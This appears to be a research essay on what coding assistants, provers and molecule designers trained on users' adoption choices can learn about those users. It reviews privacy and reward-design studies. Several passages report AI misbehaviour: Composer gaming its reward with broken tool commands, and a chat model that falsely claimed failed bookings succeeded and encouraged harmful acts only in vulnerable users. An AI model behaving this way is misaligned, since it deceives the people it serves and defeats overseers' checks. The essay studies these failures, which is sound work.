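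Technical work can also identify the people who did it. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a program to name a molecule's author from its structure, using molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of published drug research. They chose 1,815 prolific authors, most of whom they presumed to be heads of laboratories, and tested the program on molecules whose core structures were absent from its training data. Its first guess was right for 27% of molecules, and its first five guesses included a right answer for 60%. Guessing based only on how often each author appears would be right about 0.03% of the time. The test was somewhat lenient, because naming any author of the paper that reported the molecule counted as correct.

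Laboratories designed these molecules themselves. Twenty candidates from a machine would presumably all share the machine's style, so a record of which three the chemist adopted should be harder to trace. But the compounds a laboratory already has are a natural starting point for the machine, and they would carry the laboratory's style. Removing the chemist's name from the record would therefore not guarantee anonymity. As with the Netflix ratings, recognising someone is easier than learning her traits, and an observer could work out which laboratory a record came from without learning anything private about the people in it.

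With a coding assistant, the files on the screen are likely to reveal more than the choices. GitHub, which makes the Copilot assistant, says it may collect for training the outputs a person accepts or modifies, as well as the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of the project. Suppose one in 20 people with diabetes keeps a small program for logging insulin doses, and one in 2,000 people without diabetes does too, perhaps for a relative. A file name that made the program's purpose obvious would have a likelihood ratio of 100, and would alone raise the estimated probability of diabetes from 10% to about 92%. It would take more than 22,000 of the weak choices to raise it as much.

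Designers can't easily remove this context from a coding assistant, because comments and file names help it work out what the code is for. A prover is much easier to change. It could show only the shortest valid proof, so there would be no choice to record, but the mathematician would lose the longer proof that explains why the theorem is true.

### One person's profile and a general model of acceptance

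The calculations so far are about a profile of one person. A solver's operator may care more about a general model of what people accept, which doesn't require a record of who chose what.

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, built such a model on purpose. Over several months, they asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules. They trained a small neural network on more than 5,000 answers to give every molecule a single score. The network predicted the chemists' choices with an AUC above 0.74, up from about 0.6 after the first 1,000 answers, and it was still improving when the data ran out. The researchers then used the score to make a molecule-generating program favour molecules that chemists like. They published the answers without the chemists' names, and anyone can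 train the same model from them.

The study also gives an idea of what pooling discards. Agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Chemists who saw the same pair twice agreed with their own earlier answers at about 0.6, but with each other at only 0.32 to 0.40. Some of their taste was therefore stable within a person but different between people, and a pooled score can't represent that part.

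Pooling data and removing names therefore weaken the individual profile but leave the general model intact, because more people means more data for the general model. Suppose a coding assistant shows programmers two versions of the same code, and 51% pick the one that begins with a confident comment. With 10,000 picks, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the preference is just about detectable. Fifty programmers make that many picks in a day. A one-point difference that would take 110 days to reveal one programmer's trait would reveal what programmers in general fall for in one day, even if the company deleted every name first.

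Data from many people also matters for profiling individuals, since someone has to discover which choices go with a trait before anyone can infer it. A coding company would lose nothing by not collecting its users' religion or health, since code completion has no use for either. It would lose more by keeping each customer's data separate. Choung and colleagues had answers from only one company's chemists, and their model would have benefited from more. Separation also doesn't prevent a general model, since 35 people were enough to produce one.

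### Choosing what to show next

A solver that uses earlier reactions to decide what to show next could select outputs that divide people by a trait, as a recommender's operator can. Its engineers normally select for something else. The molecule-design system built by Sundin and colleagues looks for molecules that a chemist will rate highly. Its most successful method, Thompson sampling, draws one plausible guess about her preferences at random and shows her the molecules that would score best if the guess were right. She therefore sees some molecules she probably likes and others that help the system learn what she likes.

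The researchers compared Thompson sampling with showing molecules at random, using a program in place of the chemist. When the program's answers were consistent, Thompson sampling did significantly better, reaching an average score of 0.6 in fewer than 70 questions and nearly 0.8 in fewer than 170. They could not detect a difference between the methods when they added a lot of noise to the answers, or when the task was to estimate the limits for the seven properties. The questions were asked in batches, which may have made the adaptive methods look weaker than they are. Still, random selection seems acceptable in some cases, and it would prevent the system from homing in on one person's reactions. Its disadvantage is greatest when answers are consistent and few, and a chemist can give only about 200.

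Coding assistants adapt in a simpler way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) cites an outside analysis of GitHub Copilot from 2022, which found a filter that decided whether to show a suggestion. The filter computed a score from 11 pieces of information, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. It would be easy to leave out whether the previous suggestion was accepted, though programmers would see a few more unwanted suggestions.

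### Updating the system on adoption

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain explains how its makers train the model on the results. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer will accept is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

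$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training pushes the model to stay silent when $p$ is lower. The method works only with reactions to the current version of the model, so the company releases a new version and collects the next batch of data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher proportion of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. Most programmers would welcome this, but it requires the model to distinguish suggestions people will accept from those they won't. Jain presumes that the model has learned some internal estimate of the chance that a suggestion will be accepted. Such an estimate is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

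A company that left its model alone would give up useful but modest gains, judging by March 2026 figures for Composer, Cursor's agent for longer programming tasks. Cursor can retrain Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The case for live updating is stronger than these figures suggest, because engineers can simulate a computer quite faithfully, but the person using it is, according to the paper, the hardest thing to simulate.

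They also expect agents to work for longer on their own, with the user returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer, and each response would judge a finished piece of work. If 200 choices a day fell to 5, the 110 days in the example would become 12 years. The general model would learn more slowly too, but a company with a million users would still receive millions of responses a day.

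A designer who wants some of the benefit without training on every pick can choose between finished models. GitHub describes training dozens of candidate versions of a Copilot feature each month, trying the most promising on a small share of users, and recording how often they accept the suggestions. If the company picks the best of 32 versions by acceptance alone, users' choices contribute at most 5 bits to that month's model, because $\log_2 32 = 5$. They can contribute far more when every choice adjusts the model. Choosing only between finished models slows improvement, and few companies seem content to accept that. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained on data from people with individual Copilot accounts unless they opt out. It excludes its business plans, but those customers still benefit from what everyone else's data taught the model, so their experience doesn't show how good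 it would be without any such data.

The most thorough change is to replace people's verdicts with an independent check, as theorem provers mostly do. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, which tried to prove or disprove millions of statements. Lean checked each attempt, so the reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proof. AlphaProof also lost one point for every step it used, which favours short proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that other training methods built around human feedback might also work with purely algorithmic feedback.

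For the other two solvers this is only partly possible. Tests can show whether a program runs correctly on the cases they cover, but not whether it is readable or is what the programmer had in mind. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds to its target, but only after someone has made it, and a chemist may care about other properties that are hard to measure. A company that trained its designer only on measurements would have to wait longer for each result and might still get molecules that chemists refuse to make.

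### Information about people already in the system

A recommender starts with very little information about people and learns about them from their behaviour. A coding assistant starts with a general language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The study of Facebook advertisements showed that such a model doesn't need to learn from a group of users with known traits.

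Prior knowledge can spare an assistant from having to learn how people with a trait differ in their choices, but it doesn't remove the need to observe many choices. Even an assistant that knew the differences exactly would need 22,000 choices from one person to infer the trait if 51% of people with it and 50% of others chose a given option. Prior knowledge helps much more with the insulin file, which a language model can interpret immediately, and with predicting what people in general will find convincing.

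Results from theorem provers suggest how much performance a solver might lose without a general model. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover built from scratch with modest computing resources and trained first on mathematical text, then on Lean code. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of mostly competition mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, which use large language models, have reported 88.1% and 99.6%. The gap exaggerates the value of general knowledge, since the larger systems also used far more computation. Kripner and Straka leave open how the two approaches would compare with equal resources.

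AlphaProof lies in between. Its engineers trained it first on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on steps from human-written Lean proofs. It proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. So a strong prover doesn't need novels, news or conversations in its own training. But AlphaProof still depended on such text indirectly, because a language model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for it to practise on.

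Convenience, however, favours general models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several recent systems that give a general model access to Lean's tools, including one that uses the Claude Code programming agent. It finds them competitive with specialised provers on standard tests without any extra training. A mathematician who uses one of these systems is therefore using a model whose training data included writing about psychology.

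Chemistry has a subtler version of the problem. Blevins and Quigley built one program that guessed from a molecule's structure who had made it, and a second that predicted whether the molecule would act on a given protein. The second program received the protein's name and the first program's guesses, but not the structure. Its AUC was 0.652, almost the same as the 0.656 of a program that did receive the structure. They conclude that models can do well on published data by learning what different laboratories work on. The evidence for this is not clear-cut, because the guesses preserve much of the structure they came from. Blevins and Quigley could typically recover structural features from the guesses alone with an AUC of around 0.9. Still, a program that learns to design molecules from published chemistry could learn about chemists, and training it only on new measurements from many laboratories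 would be expensive.

### Is the recommender a warning or a special case?

Someone who thinks leakage is unavoidable can point out that nobody gave the French link recommender a field for politics. It learned to represent politics anyway because doing so improved its predictions. The same pressure acts on any solver whose engineers reward adoption, since learning anything about people that affects what they accept will help it earn the reward. Technical subject matter slows this down, but commercial pressure speeds it up by bringing more users, more choices and faster updates. Coding assistants already have all three. Even a solver that never learns from adoption works on problems that people chose, and usually starts from text that people wrote. From a few thousand anonymous picks, a solver could also learn roughly what reviewers let through, which is the knowledge that makes the transit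 example dangerous.

The opposing view is that a recommender is unusual because its entire job is to predict personal reactions. The only test of whether a film suits a viewer is her response to it. The catalogue covers romance, religion, politics and illness, so the items differ in the same ways that people do, and the company controls what she sees while it measures her. Even so, the strongest published predictions of sensitive traits came from Facebook Likes, not viewing logs. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, and software such as Lean can check it. If engineers train a solver on validity, the training doesn't reward it for learning about the reader.

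What people's choice of a solution reveals depends on how much of that choice correctness explains. Once Lean has accepted all five proofs, correctness can't explain why the mathematician kept the third, so her pick is purely a matter of taste. Training the prover on such picks would teach it what readers like, not which proofs are valid, but its engineers can avoid this because they don't need the picks. A chemist chooses before any laboratory test, and the moderate agreement among the Novartis chemists suggests that habit and personal experience partly take the place of the missing results.

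For provers and molecule designers, the view that recommenders are a special case is the more convincing one about individual profiles. Their users make too few choices, about things too remote from private life, for the recommender results on sensitive traits to carry over. The view is much less convincing about general models of what people accept, which form quickly wherever engineers train on pooled choices. The coding assistant is close to the recommender in both respects, mainly because it has user accounts, receives many choices and reads files.

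Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether a system should model people, because they think it important to do so either very well or not at all. A prover's designers can almost avoid modeling people, but the prover loses some performance, and nobody has yet measured fairly how much. A coding assistant's designers can stop training on adoption and delete their logs, but a program with no information about people could not understand a request written in English.

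## What have systems that learn from adopted outputs been found to learn?

Companies and researchers have trained coding assistants, a molecule scorer, image generators and chat models on people's reactions to AI outputs. They have mostly checked whether people liked the results better afterwards. No published study appears to have tested whether a technical solver trained on adoption learned about its users' traits. The closest is an experiment in which a chat model learned to treat some simulated users differently from others.

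| System | Reactions recorded | What training rewarded | Pooled or personal | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or ignoring a suggested edit | Accepted edits | Pooled | Number of suggestions, share accepted |
| Cursor Composer | Whether edits stay in the code, complaints | Signs of a satisfied user | Pooled | The same signs, in a controlled comparison |
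| Copilot's next-edit model | Volunteers' editing sessions, then acceptances in trials | Matching the volunteers' edits, then a grader's approval | Pooled | Share of suggestions shown, accepted and hidden |
| Novartis molecule score | Picks between two molecules | Predicting the pick | Pooled | Accuracy, links to known chemical properties |
| Personalised image generators | Past likes, dislikes and picks | Images that suit one person | Personal | Whether the personalised images win comparisons |
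| Chat model with simulated users | Simulated ratings | High ratings | One model for everyone, with notes on each user | Harmful replies to vulnerable and to other users |

### Coding assistants

Jain gives the rule that turns the rewards for accepted and rejected Tab suggestions into changes to Cursor's model:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = E\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

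$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $J$ for its average reward. The situation $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, and $a$ is what the model does there, which may be nothing. $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that the model does $a$ in $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The left side is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise the average reward. In effect, training makes an accepted suggestion more likely in similar situations and a rejected one less likely.

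The rule does not identify the programmer. Everyone's reactions adjust the same numbers, so the model can respond to her in particular only through her code. It could still learn to treat beginners and experts differently, since they write different code and may accept different suggestions. Jain does not report testing whether the model had learned to distinguish kinds of programmer.

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Cursor's Composer agent learned to exploit how the company recorded responses. At first they discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. They noticed that the number of edits was falling and corrected the reward.

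Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating by a model is less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done complain. But people can only complain about faults they notice, so code that looks right but contains a subtle error earns the same reward as correct code until the error causes trouble. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example illustrates this danger.

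According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company built the original Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions. If programmers accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 300-character function 30% of the time, the bracket has three times the acceptance rate, but the function yields an average of 90 accepted characters per suggestion, compared with 0.9 for the bracket. GitHub now also counts characters that people accept and keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then produced completions that were too long and padded with comments, which the engineers had to penalise.

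The Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit depends less on whether users accept its suggestions. GitHub first trained it on finished changes that programmers had submitted for review, which made it reluctant to edit half-written code. The company then trained it on recorded editing sessions by staff volunteers. In a further stage, a large language model graded the suggestions. GitHub used ordinary users' acceptances only at the end, to compare a new version with the one in use.

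| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The last column is the product of the other two, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that people accept. In May and November the rate rose while the number of accepted suggestions stayed level or fell slightly. So the gain came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected, as it did at Cursor. GitHub says the suggestions also got better, which may be true but can't be confirmed from these figures.

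Both companies plan to make their data more personal. GitHub found that some programmers wanted a more eager assistant and others a quieter one, and it is exploring a model that adjusts to each person's record of accepting, dismissing and ignoring suggestions. Cursor is looking at versions of Composer for particular organisations. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) already uses individual records, including the share of past suggestions each developer accepted and how often she changed them afterwards. These numbers describe working habits, and a habit of accepting suggestions unchanged could be quite sensitive, since it may identify people who don't check the code.

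### What the Novartis score tracked

Choung and colleagues trained a model on chemists' picks to score molecules. As with chess ratings, the gap between two molecules' scores gives the probability that a chemist prefers one to the other, about 73% for a gap of 1 and about 88% for a gap of 2. The researchers asked the chemists to picture an early stage in the search for a drug, and deliberately kept the question vague to get quick, intuitive answers.

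The researchers compared the finished score with standard chemical measures. None had a correlation above 0.4 with it, and the closest was an existing formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs. They conclude that the score captures something those measures miss, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a score can have a low correlation with each property and still be a combination of many. The network's inputs included a list of such properties, along with a description of the molecule's structure.

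Some of what it learned is recognisable as professional taste. The score was higher for molecules with ring structures common in drugs, and lower for those with long carbon chains or any of several reactive groups. It also separated approved drugs from computer-enumerated control molecules, which the standard formula did poorly. However, the drugs were larger than the control molecules, and Choung and colleagues acknowledge that size may explain much of the difference. When they used the score to steer a molecule generator, they had to stop before scores went beyond the range seen in training, because the generator then produced odd or invalid molecules that scored highly for no good reason.

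The chemists agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any pooled score can predict an individual chemist's choices. When two answers are equally common, the agreement figures of 0.32 and 0.40 mean that two chemists picked the same molecule about 66% and 70% of the time. If chemists answer independently, a model that always knew the majority's choice would then match a random chemist at most 78% to 82% of the time. On about 20 repeated pairs, chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 0.16 to a perfect 1.

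In the main rounds, the researchers gave each pair to only one of the 35 chemists and treated the whole group as "a single labelling oracle". The picks came from a questionnaire, whereas a chemist choosing what to make would have test results, so the score is better evidence of first impressions than of what chemists adopt at work.

A general language model may already reflect some of this taste. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* reuses 1,000 of the Novartis pairs to test whether such models make the same choices as the chemists. A model that did well would have a model of chemists' preferences before it was trained on any adopted molecules.

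### Image generators that learn one person's taste

Image generators make things to order, like systems that design molecules. But users judge the images mostly by taste, as they do films, so developers have good reason to learn about individual users.

*Premier* (2026) gives each user a vector, much as a recommender does, and trains it together with the parts of the generator that use it. For a new user with only a few recorded preferences, the system builds a vector as a weighted mixture of earlier users' vectors and adjusts only the weights. If two earlier users have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the new user's picks suggest weights of 0.6 and 0.4, her vector is (1.2, 0.8). Building her vector from earlier users' vectors keeps the system from overreacting to a handful of picks.

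Those weights show which earlier users she resembles. If the earlier users had stated their age or religion, anyone with the weights could guess at hers, as with collaborative filtering. The accuracy of the guess would depend on how strongly taste in pictures correlates with the trait.

Other methods personalise images without changing the generator. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) builds a small model of one user's preferences from her past feedback and uses it to guide the generator. The personalised images won 63.0% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, where 50% would mean no benefit. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collects a data set of individual preferences and uses them to rewrite the prompts. It also describes an earlier system, ViPer, which asks a new user to comment on some reference pictures and has a language model turn the comments into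 a list of visual attributes.

A description of a user's tastes can easily become a guess about the user's traits. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a system that edits pictures to match each user's earlier likes and dislikes. One of its example users likes unicorns, rainbows and bright colours, and is labelled "Imaginative Child". The system needs only these likes to edit pictures for this user. The label adds a guess about age, and an adult with the same likes would presumably get it too.

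### A chat model that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", trained the chat model on those labels, and repeated the process with the new version.

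The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, advice on risky choices and politics. At first, every simulated user rewarded some kind of bad behaviour. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable. Notes attached to each conversation described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Only the vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their drinking, gambling or stealing. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage this behavior in them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

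A rough calculation shows how strong a cue the model needs. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anyone else. The reply raises the model's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Since 2% of users are vulnerable, the cue must be more than 49 times as likely to appear with a vulnerable user as with anyone else. A note saying that someone is easily convinced is a strong enough cue, because in this experiment only vulnerable users had such notes.

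The cue can be arbitrary. In one follow-up, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful.

In another follow-up, the notes and opening messages were the same for both groups, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable. If only 2% were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, vulnerable users would be only about 7% of the people receiving harmful replies, and most of those replies would lose points. Training would then probably push the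 model to be more selective or to stop giving harmful replies, and the researchers expect the ratios to change with the share of vulnerable users.

Training on everyone's pooled ratings was enough to produce all this. The model learned from those ratings that certain kinds of people reward certain replies, and it applied that pattern to one person using a few lines about her.

Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behavior. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, didn't help much. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking model from lying about success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

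A simulation like this can show that training will find and use a difference between users if the difference affects the reward, but not how many real people would reward harmful advice or how clearly their messages would identify them. The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users, and in most experiments the ratings came from a copy of the chat model's starting version, which may give high ratings more readily than a person would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They didn't test on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, and point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead the evaluators on factual and coding questions. That study is closer to the situation of a solver, though its models had no information about the individual evaluators.

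### Reactions in chat logs

Researchers have also looked for feedback that users give in the course of ordinary chats. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. They marked every user message in 109 conversations and found that feedback was common, especially later in a conversation. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction, and praise was rare.

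Feedback was difficult to detect automatically. When the researchers asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini whether each message contained feedback, it was right 41.6% of the time. By the paper's counts, about 83% of the follow-up messages contained feedback, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about twice as often. Two of the researchers agreed substantially when they marked the same conversations, so the difficulty was mainly with the detector.

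Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering a request it should have refused. These users are a real-world counterpart to the simulated users who rewarded bad advice, but a much weaker one, because the logs contain no evidence of a model adapting to the people who gave the praise.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on the feedback by having a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint. Training one small model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewrites that took account of the complaints raised its score on a set of short questions from 6.09 to 6.86, but lowered its score on a harder set, made from real requests, from 26.0 to 23.4. Training on rewrites made without the complaints gave better results on the harder set. The researchers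 suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

Later work is more optimistic. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that people's reactions contain information a language model can't find on its own. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked while reading replies. Adding this data to the text of the replies raised the accuracy of predicting which ones people preferred from 55% to 64%. That is a larger gain than the text alone gave over guessing, but the predictions were still wrong about a third of the time. The study measured people's preferences between replies, not their traits.

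Some systems turn the log into a written description of the person. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how she likes the assistant to respond. The system in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) writes a broader description of her goals, preferences and style of communication, without using demographic information, and revises it when its predictions about her are wrong. An auditor could read such a description to see whether it mentions an illness, which isn't possible with a list of numbers.

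### The missing experiment

To find out whether a technical solver learns about its users from adoption data, researchers would have to train it with and without those data and compare what each version has learned about users. A coding assistant is the best candidate because its users make many choices.

The researchers would recruit programmers who agree to take part and answer a questionnaire about themselves, and would keep the answers out of training. They would then train two copies of one model on the same programmers' code, rewarding one copy only for suggestions that pass automatic tests and the other also for suggestions that programmers accept. They would freeze both copies, run them on sessions from programmers who took no part in training, and save the vectors that each copy computes. Finally, they would fit trait predictors to the vectors of half of these programmers and measure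 the AUC on the other half, as in the tests on recommenders' vectors.

Using the same code for both copies matters because code reveals a lot about its author. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tests whether language models can name the author of a new piece of code after being given a few samples from each of several programmers. If the comparison copy were not given the programmers' code, the adoption-trained copy could have a higher AUC because of the code rather than the programmers' choices. The researchers should also run each session with and without the record of what the programmer accepted, since only some assistants receive that record.

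Programmers' experience should be easy to detect, so failing to find it would mean that the test is too weak. Testing for religion or health would show whether the worrying results from recommenders carry over. Judging by the chat experiment, the trait most likely to appear is a tendency to accept code without checking it, because that tendency directly affects the reward. To find out whether the solver acts on this trait, the researchers could count how often each copy offers careless and careful programmers code that passes the tests but contains a planted flaw.

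The study would have to be large. If a predictor is only guessing, and the test includes $m$ people with a trait and $n$ without, chance makes the AUC vary around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 100 programmers who have the trait and 900 who don't, the standard error of the AUC under pure chance is 0.03, so an AUC below about 0.56 could easily be luck. If 5 of the 35 Novartis chemists had some trait, an AUC of 0.78 could be luck, so a study of that size couldn't answer the question.

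Some programmers might pick the compact output 51% of the time and others 50%. If each choice were independent, one day's 200 choices per programmer would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.58, which a test with 1,000 people could barely detect. Thirty days of choices would raise the AUC to about 0.86. Real choices are not fully independent, so the true figures would be lower.

Academic researchers could attempt a small version of this study. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method that adds feedback reporting to Continue, a coding plug-in. The plug-in records an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when she edits something else or does nothing for ten seconds. A programmer who spends eleven seconds reading a suggestion would therefore count as rejecting it. The study would have to allow for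 this, since careful reading is one of the traits it is meant to detect.
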